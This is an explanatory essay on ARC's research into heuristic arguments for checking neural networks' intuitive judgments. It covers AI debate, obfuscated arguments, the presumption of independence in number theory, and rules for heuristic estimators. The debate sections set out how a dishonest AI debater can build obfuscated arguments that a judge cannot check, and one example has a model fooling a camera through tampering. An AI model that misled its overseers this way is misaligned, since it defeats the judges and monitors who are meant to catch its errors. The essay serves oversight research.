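# Heuristic arguments as a way to check an AI's intuitive judgments

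## Judgments a strong AI gets right but cannot argue for

A heuristic argument is a formal argument that supports an estimate without proving it, and that further arguments can overturn. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way informally, for example by estimating how common a pattern of numbers is as if its parts were unrelated, then revising the estimate when someone points out a relation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether this kind of reasoning could have rules as exact as the rules of proof. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human intent, and ARC has worked on the question since. The question matters in practice because neural networks now make judgments that nobody can verify by proof, and heuristic arguments might offer another way to check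 them.

Suppose a neural network has learned chess from millions of finished games. It gives White an 80% chance of winning from a crowded position. The figure is right, since White wins about four in five games when strong players continue from there. But the network can't give reasons for it. It calculates the 80% through a long series of multiplications by numbers that were adjusted in training until its forecasts fitted the games. A club player can't check the figure by looking at the multiplications, and there are far too many possible continuations to read through. The network has a learned heuristic, a rule of judgment that it acquired from data and cannot spell out as checkable steps.

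In chess, the club player could at least check the judgment by having the game played out many times. People can't do that for many of the questions they want to ask an AI, such as what effects a proposed law would have.

### Debate and its judge

Debate is one of the main proposals for supervising an AI on questions too hard for its supervisors. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Training then rewards the winner, in the hope that the true answer is easier to defend.

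*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a code review. One AI writes a large change to a program and another looks for faults. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer denies that a software library called in one of those steps behaves as the coder assumes. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up a version number, without reading the program.

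Debate works because the honest debater knows which part of an argument to challenge, so the disagreement keeps narrowing. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments on debate with human debaters and human judges, mostly on physics puzzles. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning through steps or by learning from data and generalizing. Debate tests the first kind of knowledge. They had hoped it would also test much of what a model learns from data, since much of that might be supported by a long argument whose individual steps a person could follow. The debaters would examine a few branches of the argument, and the judge would come to trust the rest.

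They found instead that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. This is called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has a great many steps and only a few are bad. The honest debater can say little more than that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them must be.

An honest debater who can't find the mistake in a dishonest argument can only say that there is one somewhere. That reply isn't good enough, because a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. An honest argument can also be long, and a single error can invalidate it too. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other doubts. Spot checks barely help, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest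 one.

The honest debater could break the tie by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano point out that the debater may know this only from "an intuition based on seeing many examples". The chess network has the same problem. "I have seen many such positions" may be an excellent reason for believing something, but a liar could say it just as easily, and the judge hasn't seen the positions.

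Such arguments were easy to make. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, asserts it, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the debater either holds a position that happens to be true or has collected plausible false claims to build on. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this method worked on every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments on the same questions were unwieldy. One partial argument tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single node to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

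The evidence comes from people arguing about a handful of puzzles, and Barnes and Christiano do not report how often judges went wrong. Their broader point, which does not depend on that rate, is that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more cases than those where they could write an argument that would make a layperson who checks each step 90% confident.

### Two oracles and the price of translation

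In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving state the problem mathematically. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a term from complexity theory for a black box that answers a query in a single step. An AI's task is then a program that may consult the oracle as it runs. In one of their examples, a plan for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning includes an instruction to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and the human oracle judges whether a flaw is clear.

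Debate works very well when people can judge every step of a task. One AI writes out the complete run and predicts the human answer to each query. The other points to one step and says it is wrong. The judge checks that step, asking a human at most one actual question. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the run is, and the honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task itself.

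In the worst case, the human-readable version of a judgment could be as long as the data that a language model learned from, even though the model has condensed that data into a quick rule. To capture this, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle for the debater's heuristics. Each oracle may answer yes, no or "I don't know", and the debater's oracle can answer everything that the human one can, and more. They assume that some program can reproduce any single answer of the debater's oracle from human judgments alone, in a number of steps that grows with the length of the query. For the chess network, "how good is this for White?" is one query, but translating the answer into steps that a club player would approve may involve going through millions of positions.

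According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard model computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the original. Human judgment and neural networks are both computations, so each should be able to imitate the other within that limit. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this but argue that a polynomial slowdown can still be too large. If the human version takes the square of the AI's steps, a million steps become a trillion.

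Recursive debate seems to avoid the need to write out a full human-readable argument. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each a query to the debater's oracle, and reproducing each query takes 1,000 human-readable steps. The full translation would have a million steps, but the debaters write out only 2,000. One AI writes the original 1,000 steps, its opponent disputes one, the first AI expands that one into 1,000 human-readable steps, and the opponent picks one of those for the judge to check.

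The saving depends entirely on disputing the right step. Suppose the debater's oracle returns "I don't know" for all 1,000 queries. A liar can then fill in the answers so that one is false and neither side knows which. The honest debater has to expand every step to be sure of catching the false one, which brings the total back to a million.

A dishonest debater can easily use prime numbers to build an argument whose flaw an honest debater cannot locate. Suppose a number is the product of two very large secret primes. Fast tests reveal that it is not prime, so both debaters know the right answer. The dishonest one argues that it is prime anyway, by dividing the range of possible factors into intervals and claiming, for each interval, that it contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false. To say which, the honest debater would have to find the factors, and no published method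 can do that in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of this size. Barnes and Christiano, who introduced the example, did not expect this particular trick to fool anyone, because a proof that a primality test works looks nothing like a list of intervals. They were more worried about physics arguments, where they could find no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

Later work has narrowed the problem. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, though it also rejects some correct arguments that depend on very exact probabilities. The prover must still supply an argument that breaks into subclaims, and the chess network has no such argument.

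### Proof, sampling and heuristic argument

Apart from debate, a judge might accept a claim because of a proof, a sample of cases, or a heuristic argument. These are easiest to compare on questions with an exact mathematical definition. ARC mostly studies questions about an expectation, which is the average of some quantity over all possible inputs, each weighted by its probability. For example, the expectation of a die roll is 3.5. If a quantity is 1 when a model makes a mistake and 0 when it doesn't, its expectation is the model's error rate.

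Most of the examples involve boolean circuits or multilayer perceptrons. A boolean circuit is a fixed sequence of logical operations on bits. Each gate combines two earlier values by a rule such as AND or OR, and the value of the last gate is the output. An AND gate whose inputs are two coin flips outputs 1 a quarter of the time. For a circuit with thousands of gates, it can be extremely hard to work out how often the output is 1 on random inputs. A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network that takes in a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a simple function to each entry (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and repeats this layer by layer. With two hidden layers the formula is M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)), where the W's are the tables of weights and φ is the simple function. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) work with networks of this form in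 *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

A proof gives the strongest guarantee. If someone proves that a circuit outputs 1 on fewer than one input in a million, no later discovery can change that. But the proof has to rule out every coincidence in the circuit that might push the number up, which is often infeasible for a neural network. Without a proof, a proof checker can only return "unknown". Even when a proof about a network exists, its bound can be loose. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a small model, max-of-k, for which researchers had proved lower bounds on accuracy. A heuristic explanation that approximated the error terms instead of bounding them gave an estimate much closer to the model's true accuracy.

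Sampling requires much less, only the ability to run the system and inputs that represent the cases of interest. The estimate is then very probably close to the truth, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* estimates that about 10,000 runs are enough to notice that a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs rather than 50%. Sampling is impractical for very rare events. Christiano and colleagues calculate that it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², more than any computer will ever draw. Samples from today's inputs are also a poor guide to future inputs if the two differ, and sampling gives an estimate without explaining why it holds.

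A heuristic argument requires access to the system's internals and some account of which parts of the structure matter. ARC gives the example of a detector that goes off only when three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If the system's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the detector goes off with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas waiting for the detector to go off would take about 10¹⁸.

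But if someone only presumed that the three conditions were unrelated, and the conditions in fact always occur together, the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. An argument of this kind is defeasible, meaning that it is open to revision when somebody points out a new consideration. Christiano and colleagues concede that even a valid argument can move an estimate away from the truth by bad luck. The judge therefore gets a best guess based on the connections found so far, and its value depends on how well people have looked for them.

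### What an argument could establish

In the chess example, an argument could support any of three claims. The first is that White will probably win from this position. That argument would be about chess and would not involve the network. The second is that the network is reliable, which an argument could support by estimating the average error of its forecasts over positions of some specified kind. The third is that this particular forecast of 80% came from the mechanism that produces the network's forecasts in general, and not from a quirk triggered by an odd arrangement of pieces.

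Success at one of these doesn't carry over to the others. A network that is reliable on average can be badly wrong about the position on the board, and an answer produced by the usual mechanism deserves trust only if that mechanism is reliable. But a judge who had both an estimate of the network's reliability and evidence that the usual mechanism was at work would have a decent reason to believe the 80% without following any of the chess. This is about as close as one can get to checking a judgment based on having seen many such positions.

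The machine learning applications that Christiano and colleagues have in mind are of these last two kinds. They want better estimates of how often a model fails when failures are rare or happen only on inputs that are hard to sample. They also want to distinguish identical outputs that have different causes. In their example, a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face, either because a person in the room will be smiling or because someone will have tampered with the camera. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC names mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that arise in an unusual way, as its most promising approach to such cases.

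In a footnote to the 2022 paper, ARC says it mainly wants heuristic arguments for reasoning about neural networks, and does not expect them to capture the reasoning that networks perform. ARC grants that a network trained to predict mathematical truths might itself become a good heuristic estimator (a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess), but the aim would still be to understand what the network had learned. This research could give a club player an estimate of how far to trust the chess network's intuition, but not a translation of that intuition into reasons the player can weigh.

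The player would not read the argument behind the estimate either. ARC expects that an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would read it, and the judge would have to trust the algorithm. Most interpretability research instead tries to give people a partial understanding of what a network does.

We are far from that goal for current models. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, considers giving randomly generated math problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The model's success rate is high and easy to measure, but no one can deduce it from how the model works. Christiano contrasts this with mathematics and physics, where people have almost always eventually explained the surprising results of computational experiments.

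To check a learned judgment with a heuristic argument, someone would have to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Write an argument that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.
2. Turn a set of such arguments into a single estimate.
3. Score the argument by how much of the behavior it leaves unexplained.
4. Test the estimate against random sampling with the same computing time.
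5. Find the argument inside a network that training has shaped, where nobody put it there by design.
6. Connect it to facts that the network learned from data and that no definition implies.
7. Protect the result from a debater who picks valid arguments in order to mislead.

No one has carried this out from end to end. Wu and colleagues beat sampling on wide, untrained networks with random weights. In June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still listed wide-ranging estimators among the ingredients ARC's plan requires. ARC's most ambitious goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and extending the methods to models trained on real-world data. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving them before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's research obsolete.

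## Writing an argument that assumes independence until shown otherwise

The presumption of independence is a default for combining estimates. Suppose someone has estimates for the expectations of X and Y but knows nothing about how X and Y are related. The default estimate for the expectation of their product is then E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues consider the rule almost inevitable for anyone who has to make a best guess, since they have no reason to guess a positive correlation over a negative one. In the arguments they collect, it is the only step that is not ordinary deduction.

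Number theorists already reason this way. Tao (2012), in *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*, gave two rules for treating fixed mathematical facts as if they were chance events. The "basic heuristic" gives a first guess, that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. The "advanced heuristic" revises this guess when the events have a known correlation and no others are suspected. They should behave as if they were independent once that correlation is taken into account.

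### Twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many such pairs. By the prime number theorem, a random integer up to a large number N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard. If we presume that x being prime and x + 2 being prime are independent, the probability of both is about 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs up to N. This count grows without limit as N increases. If the pairs are also independent of one another, there are infinitely many of them with probability 1.

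This first guess ignores some relations between x and x + 2. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers integers between e¹⁰⁰ and e¹⁰¹, of which about 1% are prime. The first guess for twin primes is therefore 0.01%. But if x is prime, x and x + 2 are both odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as an arbitrary one, so the estimate doubles to 0.02%. A large prime also leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. The chance that x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 is therefore one-half, compared with two-thirds for an arbitrary number, which lowers the estimate to 0.015%. The same calculation for 5 lowers it by another sixteenth, and larger primes have smaller and smaller effects. All the known corrections together raise the first guess by about 30%.

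The same reasoning fails for pairs x and x + 1. It predicts N/ln²N prime pairs up to N and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. But one of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes. The mistaken estimate looks the same as the good one until someone mentions parity. A judge who could never have counted the primes can still check the parity argument quickly.

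Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate is uncertain. One is chance. For example, the first guess is about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are actually four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009, but that difference is no reason to abandon the argument. The other is defeasibility, which means that a new observation, like the one about parity, can change the estimate altogether. The probability that a heuristic argument yields covers only chance, so an argument that overlooks parity could give probability 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime.

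Proving the twin prime conjecture has been much harder. In 2013 Zhang Yitang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and a collaboration that included Tao lowered the bound to 246 the next year. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Su Weijie announced a bound of 186, found with the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the conjecture was still far from solved.

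### Fermat's equation for fourth powers

Fermat's last theorem states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is an integer greater than 2. Mathematicians have proved it, so we can compare a heuristic estimate with the right answer as the estimate changes. Christiano and colleagues work through the case n = 4.

Let a be the larger of the two numbers on the left. Then a⁴ + b⁴ is greater than a⁴ and at most 2a⁴, a range that contains a⁴ integers. Exactly a of these integers have the form a⁴ + b⁴, and about 0.19a of them are fourth powers. If the two properties are unrelated, the expected number of integers with both is a × 0.19a / a⁴, or 0.19/a². Summing this over all values of a, with 0.19a rounded down to a whole number each time, gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists.

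The simplest way to revise this estimate is to check a small case. The first value of a for which the range contains a fourth power is 6, and it contributes about half a percentage point to the estimate. The only fourth power in the range is 7⁴ = 2,401. It exceeds 6⁴ by 1,105, which is not a fourth power because it falls between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296. Removing this case lowers the estimate to 2.3%. The lack of a solution at a = 6 needs no deeper explanation, since its probability under the argument was already 99.5%.

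Different values of a are also related, which the estimate did not account for. Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another. So if any solution exists, there is one whose numbers share no common factor, and we only need to look for those. On average this leaves 6/π² of the candidates, or about 61%, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%.

Numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ are more common near the bottom of the range, and so, to a lesser degree, are fourth powers. Two sets concentrated in the same part of the range overlap more often than two evenly spread ones, so the estimate rises by about 18%, to 1.7%.

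The estimate should also account for remainders, because a fourth power always leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5. If a is a multiple of 5 and b is not, then a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 1, as does every fourth power not divisible by 5. That makes a match four times as likely as it would be if the remainders were spread evenly over 1 to 4. If a is not a multiple of 5, a match is slightly less likely than before. Together, these adjustments raise the estimate by a third, to 2.2%. Other divisors lead to similar adjustments, but they don't consistently raise or lower the estimate.

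There are no solutions, so two of these four revisions moved the estimate away from the truth, although each was valid. In practice, checking more small cases settles the matter, because solutions become much less likely as the numbers grow. Christiano and colleagues say that a modest number of checks brings the probability of no solution to 99.99%, though this figure is still open to revision.

### Cubes, where one identity overturns the estimate

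For n = 3, the expected number of solutions for each a is roughly proportional to 1/a. The sum of these terms grows slowly but without limit, so by this argument a solution exists with probability 1. There should be about one solution with a and b up to 100, and about three with a and b up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. Under the argument, that outcome had a probability of about 1/e³, or 5%, so the failed search is suspicious but not decisive.

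An algebraic identity explains it. Write A for a³ and B for b³. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (B³ + 6AB² + 3A²B − A³)³ = (3abc(A² + AB + B²))³.

One solution therefore generates a series of others that are not just multiples of the first, so the solutions for different values of a are far from independent. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this identity centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, but finding it was not trivial.

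Tao notes that the equation describes an elliptic curve, on which known solutions can be combined to make new ones. The heuristic suggests that a typical equation of this type has a slowly growing number of solutions, but in fact some of these equations have most of the solutions and others have only finitely many. Tao saw no comparable structure in the ABC conjecture, the subject of the 2012 post, but added that a less obvious correlation could still exist.

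Christiano and colleagues consider the cubic case unusual, and point to a similar equation where the simple argument gave a better answer than Euler did. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

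A commenter on *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct*, a LessWrong post, offered $500 for interesting cases in which the naive argument misleads and only a much more sophisticated one can correct it. The best case the commenter had found was Chebyshev's bias. One would expect primes to leave remainders 1 and 3 equally often when divided by 4, but in 1853 Chebyshev noticed that 3 is slightly more common. The even split turned out to apply to primes and their powers taken together. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 slightly more often.

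Christiano and colleagues noted in 2022 that this explanation can be derived from a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. In November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), their work also proves a generalization of it. The heuristic explanation had been available for decades by then.

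### Finding a reason and inferring that there is one

The estimates for twin primes and Fermat's equation start from definitions and work forward. ARC calls such estimates deductive. An inductive estimate instead starts from observed cases and assumes that the other cases are similar.

ARC illustrates the difference with a network that takes n bits as input. A simple heuristic argument suggests that the network's average output is 0 but gives no other information about its structure. Someone then runs the network on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. A sampling method estimates the average as 1, because it treats the 100 inputs as representative. A deductive estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, which is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for 100-bit inputs. It counts the 100 observed outputs and keeps the default of 0 for all the others, since nothing in the argument connects them to the inputs that were run.

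If the network always outputs 1, the sampling method is right and the deductive estimator is about as wrong as it could be. Christiano and colleagues grant that consistent results from random samples are far more convincing than a heuristic argument, because there is no key consideration left to overlook. But they object that these results are only evidence that something about the network makes it output 1, and don't show what that is. ARC believes that a short explanation would exist in such a case, and wants the estimator to return 1 only when given that explanation.

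Christiano and colleagues hope that heuristic arguments can keep two advantages of proof without its certainty, because neither advantage comes from certainty. First, a proof that a circuit always outputs 1 identifies the properties responsible, so an engineer can see how to change the circuit without losing that behavior. Second, a proof requires some understanding of the circuit. Cryptographers can scramble a circuit so that it computes the same function but nobody can follow how. Sampling works equally well on the scrambled version, but an efficient proof would have to undo the scrambling.

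Neyman gives a small example of what an explanation adds to an estimate. A circuit takes three positive integers a, b and c and accepts them if the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. Sampling would show that it accepts about a third of the time. A deductive argument reaches the same figure by noting that b is the largest of the three about a third of the time, and that both maximums then equal b. With this explanation, one can see that 7, 2, 7 passes for a different reason, that a equals c, which one could not learn from the acceptance rate alone.

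Banning randomness would not make the distinction exact, even though sampling is random and proof is not. Christiano and colleagues explain that a program could replace the random inputs with a fixed list, produced by a complicated function whose values only look random. Cryptographers strongly believe that some functions of this kind would give accurate estimates for every circuit. The program would be deterministic, but it would reveal no more about the circuit than ordinary sampling does. The problem with both methods is that they extrapolate from the inputs that were run to those that were not.

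Neither ARC nor Neyman has a formal definition of a deductive estimate. ARC's working test in 2025 was whether a method avoids both random and pseudorandom sampling, a test it called simple but "not entirely correct". For now, researchers have to decide case by case whether a method counts as deductive, and the claim that deductive estimates explain behavior rests on intuition about examples like these.

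### The Cramér model and logical induction

Tao's rules depend on what counts as an "obvious reason" for a correlation, which he admits is subjective. Two older lines of work avoid that judgment in different ways.

The Cramér model replaces the primes with a random set that includes each integer x greater than 1 with probability 1/ln x. A statement is probably true of the primes if it is almost certainly true of such a set. In 1971 Erdős and Ulam similarly replaced the perfect powers with a random set of about the same density to study Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians can prove theorems about these sets because the sets are random.

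Mathematicians can't prove that the primes resemble the random set in the respect that matters. Unlike the primes, the random set contains infinitely many consecutive pairs x and x + 1. It also has too few twin primes, since the real density is about 30% higher. Mathematicians usually apply the model only to "global" questions about primes, and they decide informally which questions those are. Christiano and colleagues explain that the model can't easily be fixed by adding true properties of the primes and treating them as otherwise random, because someone free to choose which properties to add could reach any conclusion. They would prefer to derive the Cramér model from simpler principles that also cover questions outside number theory.

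Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. After seeing that a property holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on, it learns to predict that the property will hold for the next number. But the argument from 1/ln²N would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture unless it had already seen many such arguments make good predictions.

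Much like the club player with the chess network, a logical inductor could therefore learn from a track record that heuristic arguments are reliable, but it couldn't tell from the content of a particular argument whether that argument is sound. Christiano and colleagues say mathematicians are in a similar position today, since they have seen heuristic arguments succeed but have no exact account of what makes one valid. A heuristic estimator would have to respond to the content of the argument rather than to a track record.

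### Which judgments have this form

Number theory is the most favorable case. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. About 30% follow from the Cramér model and about 6% from the kind of counting used for Fermat's equation, while many of the others need their own argument. They warn against taking these numbers too seriously. They judged what was convincing themselves, and without formal rules nobody can measure how often an equally convincing argument could be made for a false statement.

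This kind of argument also works in physics. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls on a frictionless pool table, all starting in the left half and moving in random directions at one meter per second. Finding the probability that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds would in principle require tracking 60 numbers together, four for each ball. Presuming that the balls are independent reduces this to tracking the four numbers of a single typical ball, and gives an answer extremely close to 50%. The same calculation would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which are too many to simulate.

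The presumption leaves out some possibilities here too. If every ball happens to travel almost straight up and down the table, parallel to the dividing line, the balls may never collide and will all stay on the left. Over long times, this unlikely case accounts for most of the remaining bias toward the left. Such an estimate would also be completely wrong for a physical system that gives rise to life, so proving the estimate accurate would require proving that life is rare in the system.

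Experts also judge conjectures for reasons that don't involve independence. *Is it plausible* (2023) discusses the principle that a conjecture becomes more credible when it implies things already known to be true. Christiano and colleagues mention doubting a theorem because it contains the constant 3.14158, which looks as if it should have been π. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that when mathematicians give a probability to an unproved statement, they are mainly judging whether a reason for it is likely to exist. If so, an expert's judgment can be well founded even if the expert can't state any argument for it, and someone else may find the argument later.

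Many everyday judgments have the right form but get their numbers from experience. Neyman gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second positive result, from an equally strong test that is independent of the first, would raise it to about 9%. But if the second test tends to give false positives for the same people as the first, 9% is too high. The estimate for twin primes is revised in the same way, except that anyone can work out the effect of parity from the definition of a prime, whereas only medical data can show whether the tests' false positives are correlated.

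The chess network may arrive at its 80% partly this way. An extra pawn and an exposed enemy king each improve White's chances, and a first guess could combine the two effects as if they were unrelated. Someone might then point out that an exposed king matters more while the queens are on the board. The size of each effect would still have to be estimated from finished games. If the network instead judges a position by its overall resemblance to training positions, there may be no separate effects to combine.

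An argument about the network's own calculations avoids that problem, because every multiplication inside the network is exactly defined. Once someone has specified which positions to average over, they can assume that the network's internal quantities are independent and then look for corrections. They can do this even if the network's knowledge of chess doesn't divide into parts.

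## Turning a set of arguments into an estimate

In the examples from number theory, mathematicians decided for themselves how much each new consideration should change the estimate. A program that checks a neural network needs a fixed rule for this. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues asked whether a heuristic estimator could provide one. A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value.

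A heuristic estimator is modeled on a proof verifier. A verifier takes a statement and a purported proof, and returns "true", "false" or, if the text proves nothing either way, "unknown". A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even if it is given no arguments. Neither program looks for arguments, so someone else has to find them, and their quality limits the quality of the estimate.

A verifier needs only one proof to settle a question, but no heuristic argument is conclusive, so a heuristic estimator takes a set of arguments as input. If Alice gives a reason to believe a statement and Bob gives a reason to doubt it, the best guess should reflect both.

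*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of twenty digits, the sixth after the decimal point in each of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate is 78, which is the correct sum.

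Combining arguments is harder when they overlap. Suppose that Ann can do any of three jobs, Ben can do the first two, and Cara can do only the first. The only way to give each of them a different job they can do is to give Cara the first, Ben the second and Ann the third. For a large staff, nobody knows an efficient way to count such assignments, so an estimate would be useful. In this example, six of the nine person-job pairs are feasible, so a randomly chosen pair is feasible with probability 2/3. There are six ways to give each person a different job, and if the three pairs in each are independent, the expected number of workable assignments is 6 × (2/3)³, or about 1.78.

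One argument is that the three pairs must involve three different people. Ann can do a randomly chosen job with probability 1, Ben with probability 2/3 and Cara with probability 1/3, so the estimate falls to 6 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 1.33. Another argument is that the pairs must involve three different jobs. This also gives about 1.33, because all three people can do the first job, two can do the second and one can do the third.

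Each argument alone multiplies the first guess by 3/4. If the two corrections are independent, an estimator given both arguments should apply both, which gives 1.78 × 3/4 × 3/4 ≈ 1. This happens to be the right answer. Christiano and colleagues derive this multiplication rule for tables of zeros and ones by presuming independence again.

The 2022 paper used the same rule for a related problem, adding up the weights of all round trips through a network that visit every point once. A trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. Christiano and colleagues found that the combined estimate was better than the estimate from either argument alone on many kinds of random networks. But when a few links were much heavier than the rest, it could be much worse than the crude first guess. The method involves drawing links at random, with heavier links more likely, and checking that one link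 leaves each point and one arrives. Drawing the same link twice breaks both requirements at once, so the two corrections weren't independent. After a further correction for repeated links, the estimate was usually much better than the one from either argument alone.

### What a good estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that an estimator should have. G(Y | Π) denotes the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π.

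The estimate of a constant should be that constant, so G(2 | Π) = 2. This rule covers only numbers that are already written out, so G(2 × 2 | Π) doesn't have to be 4 until Π includes an argument that shows the multiplication.

Estimates should also be linear, meaning that G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π) for any fixed numbers a and b. Some simple methods violate this, such as estimating a quantity by the midpoint of the narrowest range that anyone has proved for it. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0. The midpoint method gives 1/2 for each product, so its estimates add up to 2 instead of 1.

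Respect for proofs means that a proof also works as a heuristic argument. A proof that X is at least 0 should be convertible into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever else is in the set. Together with linearity, this covers every proven upper or lower bound and gives equal estimates to quantities that are provably equal. In the version for circuits, Neyman requires estimates to respect only proven linear constraints. A proof of a nonlinear constraint might show that a circuit outputs 1 on either fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of its inputs. An estimate of one-half would then be a reasonable compromise, although it can't be the true value.

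Adding an irrelevant argument, repeating an argument, or reordering the arguments shouldn't change the estimate. Finally, an estimator should apply the presumption of independence. If nothing in Π gives a reason to think X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π). This presumption and the rule about irrelevant arguments are still informal, because nobody has defined exactly what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related.

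The list does not require every argument to improve the estimate, since valid ones sometimes don't, as with Fermat's equation for fourth powers.

### A test for spurious arguments

An estimator might have all six properties and still accept bad arguments. Nobody has a definition of a bad argument either, so Christiano and colleagues start from cases in which experts would be very surprised by any large revision. Suppose that a convincing informal argument gives the estimate μ for a quantity X. A good estimator should then pass this test:

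There is an argument π such that, for every set Π that contains π, G(X | Π) ≈ μ.

Here π is a formal version of the informal argument, and writing it should take only routine work. The other arguments in Π can be anything, including ones chosen to mislead. If any of them moves the estimate far from μ, either the estimator has accepted a spurious argument or someone has made a surprising discovery.

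How close the estimate has to stay to μ depends on the problem. One example is the question of whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, output all zeros. If the output bits are unbiased and independent, a given input does so with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, and if their outputs are also independent of one another, the probability that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Arguments that change this figure by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major event in cryptography.

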